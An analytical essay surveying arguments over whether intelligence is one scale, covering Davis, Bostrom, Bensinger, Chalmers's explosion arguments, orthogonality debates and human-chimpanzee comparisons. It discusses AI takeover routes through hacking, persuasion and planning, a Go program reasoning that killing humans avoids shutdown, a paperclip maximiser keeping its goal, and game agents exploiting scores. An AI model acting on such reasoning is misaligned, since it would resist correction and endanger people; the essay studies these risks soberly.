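Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, thought Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* depended heavily on a single scale of intelligence. In his review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence* (Davis 2014), he complained that the book treats intelligence as a potentially infinite quantity with one value for each mind. He expected Bostrom to call this a simplification, but argued that without it there is much less reason to expect machines to pass quickly from human to superhuman intelligence.

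Bostrom borrowed Yudkowsky's idea that, on a scale of intelligence, Einstein and the village idiot are much closer together than a human and a mouse. He inferred that a machine would take far longer to get from mouse to average human than from there to Einstein. Davis agreed about the distances but not about the time. He argued that researchers know less about what made Einstein exceptional than about the thinking that everyone does, because there are so few people like him to study.

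Davis also accused Bostrom of assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity made humans enormously powerful. Davis replied that the much larger increase before humans appeared had no such effect. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to us what an elephant is to a mouse, more intelligent but not correspondingly more powerful.

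Rob Bensinger replied for MIRI in February 2015. He agreed that intelligence has many dimensions and said that Bostrom did too. Bostrom had written that his equations were "intended for illustration only", and that one could represent a mind's abilities as a surface in many dimensions, which amounts to an ability profile. Bensinger then restated the case as five questions:

- Will the first superintelligent AI come from systems that improve themselves?
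- How much of the improvement will come from an ability, such as programming, that helps to improve itself?
- Will those gains speed up or keep stalling?
- Will they spread to the abilities we care about more, such as strategy, manipulation and hacking?
- How fast will all this happen?

None of these questions mentions overall intelligence, so Bensinger showed that one can state the worry without a single scale. But Davis had complained mainly about Bostrom's confidence in a fast transition, and he has a point there. An equation that treats intelligence as one quantity gives a date for superintelligence. If intelligence is a profile of separate abilities, programming ability might double every month and strategic ability every decade, so there would be no single date to forecast.

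Bensinger defended the use of vague quantities with the example of a Sumerian merchant 5,000 years ago, soon after the invention of writing. The merchant predicts that writing will make society's "knowledge level" rise faster and faster. He is roughly right, even though no such single quantity exists. The example supports predicting a general direction, but the merchant could hardly have predicted the timing of a specific invention such as printing.

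In the same reply, Bensinger saw no obvious reason to expect a number even as informative as *g* for advanced AI systems. Benchmarks have since produced something like such a number. It helps rank models, but it doesn't answer Bensinger's fourth question, because it doesn't show that improving a model's programming would also improve its judgement.

### Arguments from speed

Speed has a unit and a true zero, so claims about faster machines avoid most of the trouble with measuring intelligence. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) describes a "speed explosion" that requires no increase in intelligence. If computers double in speed after every two years of work by their designers, and the designers are programs running on those computers, then the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on. The speed would become infinite after four years if physics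 allowed it.

Davis gave little weight to speed, because "all that running faster does is to save you time". If one machine is ten times as fast as another, the slower one can do all the same things in ten times the time. This is true of tasks without a deadline, such as a crossword, but in a timed chess game or a war, the slower side can lose because of the delay.

Bensinger answered that saving time was the sort of ability that worried Bostrom. Transistors switch more than a million times as fast as neurons fire, and Bostrom thought a millionfold speed-up over human brains was physically possible. Bensinger calculated that, at that rate, AI scientists could make about 115 years of intellectual progress in an hour and 250,000 years in three months. He compared this to sending someone a thousand years into the past with all the modern knowledge and technology they wanted. Such a person could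 conceivably become one of the most powerful people alive.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), Davis gave an opposing example in which a genius from 2019 is put into a Neolithic village, and the villagers can kill him no matter how intelligent he is. According to a note to the interview, Bensinger's traveller takes technology as well as knowledge, which may account for much of the difference. A machine would have the knowledge, but it would get the equipment only if someone supplied it or failed to guard it.

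Bensinger conceded in a footnote that thinking speed might not be the limit. If a breakthrough first requires a massive particle accelerator, building it may matter more than thinking speed, and would make the AI's progress easier to monitor. The same limit applies to ordinary experiments. Suppose a project takes 50 days of thinking and 50 days of experiments. Thinking a million times faster cuts the first part to about four seconds, but the project still takes 50 days. The figure of 250,000 years therefore applies only to work that needs almost no experiments, such as pure mathematics.

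### Chalmers's version without intelligence

Chalmers also restated the intelligence explosion for readers who doubt that intelligence is one thing. He replaced it with two abilities, G and H. G might be programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning, or any other ability that we care about. His argument has two premises:

1. We can build machines with more G than we have, and each gain in G brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build machines with G.
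2. Any level of H will follow from a large enough gain in G.

If both are true and nothing intervenes, G explodes and H explodes with it. Suppose each machine has 10% more G than the one that built it. G then reaches a hundred times its starting level after 49 generations. If a hundredfold gain in H requires a thousandfold gain in G, H takes 73 generations to grow that much.

This version does not rank minds overall, but it still needs a scale for G, and premise 1 uses ratios. Suppose programming ability doubles from 2 to 4, 8 and 16. Someone who measures the same machines by the base-2 logarithm of that ability will record 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the gains shrink from 100% to 50% and then 33%. Chalmers noticed this problem for measures of intelligence and replied that we should use only measures that match our intuitions. With programming we can do a little better by measuring something that matters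 in practice, such as the length of the jobs a model can finish.

Premise 2 is the main new claim that the argument's defenders have to support. Good's argument uses "intelligence" for both G and H, so a gain in one seems to be a gain in the other. Once we separate them, defenders have to show that better programming brings better science, persuasion or military planning. Chalmers called this a substantive open question, and he found such a link more plausible for scientific ability than for happiness.

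Bottlenecks could make premise 2 false. Suppose H depends on programming, experimental skill and judgement, and only programming improves. If the three combine as a geometric mean, H can still rise without limit, although doubling it requires eight times as much programming ability. If they combine as a harmonic mean, H has a ceiling, so premise 2 fails however fast programming improves.

Chalmers has a good reply to this. A machine that improves at programming need not become better at H itself if it can build other systems that are. Good designers may not be happier than other people, but they might be better at creating happy systems. A program with no aptitude for chemistry could likewise train a separate model to do it.

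This reply also weakens any objection based on studies of human training. Practice at memory tasks did not convincingly improve people's arithmetic, but nobody in those studies could build a new part of the brain for arithmetic. A machine might be able to do the equivalent. It would still need data and some way to tell good answers from bad ones. For chemistry, those come partly from laboratories, and for judgement there is often no automatic check. An explosion in programming might therefore spread quickly to some abilities and slowly to others, roughly as METR's comparison of checkable and open-ended tasks would suggest.

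Chalmers's argument needed G and H to go together only in one kind of system that we know how to build, not in every possible mind. He thought motivation was a more serious obstacle than missing correlations, because people might refuse to build such machines, or the machines might not want to build successors. Bensinger found this version of the argument more plausible than Bostrom's. That seems right, because Chalmers's version assumes less about intelligence, though it leaves more to be settled by evidence.

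### Two meanings of intelligence in one argument

A different objection is that risk arguments change the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set out the standard argument like this:

1. People may well build superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
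3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Bostrom called the second premise the orthogonality thesis, after the mathematical word for being at right angles. He claimed that if we plot intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, a mind could be at more or less any point. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

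Müller and Cannon think each premise is true on its own. But premise 1 is about general intelligence, the kind people have, which includes the ability to ask whether a task is worth doing. Premise 2 is about instrumental intelligence, skill at finding the means to a given end. If both premises are about general intelligence, premise 2 looks doubtful, because a machine that far surpassed us in every domain would surpass us in ethics and might give up a bad goal. If both are about instrumental intelligence, premise 1 looks doubtful, because a program can be superhuman at finding chess moves and have no information about the world beyond the board.

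Müller and Cannon illustrate the difference with a vastly improved Go program. Writers on AI risk expect it to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Yet they don't expect it to realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon call this distinction arbitrary. They also compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war.

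The example of the general is weaker than it seems. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, and a purely instrumental thinker could also revise a lesser goal to serve a greater one. The example shows that instrumental intelligence can be very broad, as premise 1 requires.

The mathematician Olle Häggström makes a related reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that the machine could consider whether killing is wrong without changing its goal. Suppose it wants only paperclips and asks itself whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by its current standard, the number of paperclips. Switching would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch.

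Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the paperclip machine changes its goal, and promises a huge number of paperclips if it does. The paperclip machine agrees because changing its goal will result in more paperclips.

Häggström admits that his defence could fail, because there might be objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent mind would discover and feel bound to obey. He doubts this, but accepts that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a stable goal like making paperclips.

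In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung separates moral understanding from moral motivation. A machine might write excellent papers on ethics without caring about acting morally. Some philosophers hold that people who sincerely judge an act to be wrong must feel some motivation not to do it. Dung replies that, on this view, a machine that says killing is wrong and then kills everyone is not making a sincere moral judgement, which does not make the machine any less dangerous.

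Dung also gives some evidence from existing systems. Developers can train a game-playing program to pursue almost any score with great skill, even when the result is pointless. Some programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game. He leaves open whether developers could similarly combine a superintelligence's wide range of abilities with almost any goal. Some complex abilities might develop only alongside certain goals.

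These replies are fairly convincing against the charge that the argument is invalid, and the dispute depends very little on a single scale of intelligence. The orthogonality thesis mentions a "level of intelligence", but Häggström says in a footnote that intelligence has many dimensions. He counts a mind as becoming more intelligent if it improves on at least one dimension and gets worse on none, which gives only a partial order.

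We can also restate the thesis in terms of ability profiles, so that almost any profile can be combined with almost any goal. The risk argument needs only the weaker claim that some dangerous profile can be combined with some bad goal. Müller and Cannon come close to granting this. They accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very significant damage, perhaps cause a catastrophe, but they don't think this would be due to superintelligence.

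### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky also no longer holds to the single scale, if he ever did. In *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, which accompanies their 2025 book on AI risk, he and Nate Soares answer "No" and cite Davis's review. They accept that more intelligence may not always bring more power, and that abilities can run into bottlenecks. But they see no reason for AI to hit a limit right at the human level. They point out that animal intelligence isn't a single quantity either, yet there is a clear gap between humans and chimpanzees, and a similar gap could open between machines and humans.

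The comparison shows that one kind of mind can overwhelm another even if nobody can rank all minds on a single scale. Yudkowsky and Soares need this claim for their argument, and it seems undeniable. It is less clear what caused the gap between the two kinds of mind, and whether the same cause would operate again.

In *Humans have evolved specialized skills of social cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave a large set of tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half to find out how early the gap appears and in which abilities. The children and the chimpanzees did about equally well on tasks involving the physical world, but the children did better than both kinds of ape on tasks involving other individuals. The researchers took this as evidence that humans have special social skills, rather than simply more general intelligence. They think these skills appear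 early and let us learn from others and exchange knowledge.

The chimpanzees in the study were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*, while the children had most of their development ahead of them. A general ability to learn could therefore still explain part of the difference between adult humans and adult chimpanzees. But the study makes it harder to treat that difference as a human advantage in all abilities from the start.

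Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, goes further and argues that the difference between humans and chimpanzees in understanding and technology is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which cannot happen again. He points to symbolic language and to technology that each generation can build on. Humans already have both, so a machine can't surpass us by being the first to have them.

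Vinding is right that this step can't happen twice, but there may be others. Bensinger lists some advantages that Bostrom expected machines to have, including the ability to copy themselves and share memories. A surgeon can't pass on ten years of training to a thousand colleagues overnight, but a machine might be able to. No one knows whether this would matter as much as language did.

Humans and chimpanzees are also only one pair of species. The forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* proposes looking at more examples, such as chimpanzees and leopards. Chimpanzees are presumably more intelligent than leopards, but they don't rule over them. Grace makes the same point about elephants and gnats. Perhaps intelligence brings control only above some threshold, which humans crossed and elephants did not. That would fit Davis's observation that brains grew for a long time with little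 effect on power, but it doesn't show where the next threshold is, if there is one.

If human power comes mostly from society, we should compare machines with humanity as a whole. Grace notes that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it. She argues that a machine twice as clever as anyone would not get technology twice as good as ours, but would only be able to buy a larger share of the technology that everyone else uses. This is a good reason to doubt that one slightly superhuman machine could quickly take over, but it doesn't apply to millions of machines working together, because they would be a society of their own.

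### What each argument requires

The arguments differ a great deal in how much they assume about intelligence.

| What the argument requires | Examples | The main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| A full ranking of minds, usually with units | Bostrom's growth equations; forecasts that intelligence will grow a thousandfold | The result depends on how someone weights the abilities |
| Abilities that rise together | Good's explosion; Chalmers's version with G and H | Gains in programming may not spread |
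| Much faster thinking | Chalmers's speed explosion; Bensinger's AI scientists | Experiments and construction may not speed up |
| Enough ability in a few dangerous domains | Takeover through hacking, persuasion and planning; Armstrong's lopsided minds | One missing ability may be enough to stop the plan |

The arguments in the top row face the most serious problems, because they rely on a growth rate for intelligence, which requires a quantity that can grow. They also make the most dramatic forecasts. Thorstad criticised a hypothesis of this kind. Someone who accepts all his objections could still believe that machines will become good enough at hacking and persuasion to be dangerous.

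In a footnote, Dung makes the weaker claim that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, if it were better than people in some strategically important domains. Chilson and Schwitzgebel borrow the term "savant" for systems with such uneven abilities.

An overall score can be misleading about such a system. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan to seize a country's computer networks requires at least 60 for hacking, 50 for persuasion and 40 for planning. A machine with scores of 95, 95 and 30 has a total of 220, but it can't carry out the plan. A machine with 60, 50 and 40 can, although its total is only 150. The bottleneck objection is strong here, because the first machine's high hacking score doesn't make up for its poor planning. But a human accomplice might make up for the ten-point shortfall in planning.

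A machine could be dangerous without being intelligent. In the AI Impacts interview, Davis warned against building robots that can easily copy themselves, and compared them to the rabbits people introduced to Australia. Such robots would only have to reproduce faster than people could get rid of them. He gave autonomous AI a less than 1% chance of being one of our major problems in the next two hundred years, but thought it fairly likely that people would use AI to cause serious harm.

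The argument that machines will slowly gather power doesn't need a single scale either, though people often put it in those terms. It needs machines to be better or cheaper than people at a large share of paid work, and to keep some of what they earn. Grace doubts the second condition, because the money would normally go to the machines' owners. Even a machine that ranked above every human on any scale of intelligence would gain little this way if it couldn't own anything.

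Arguments about dangerous domains need a threshold for how much ability is dangerous, and that threshold can change. Grace points out that we should compare an AI system with people who have the latest AI tools, not with people working alone. A hacking program that could have broken into any bank ten years ago may fail today if the bank uses a similar program to find and fix its weaknesses. The same program might still succeed against a small hospital that hasn't updated its software.
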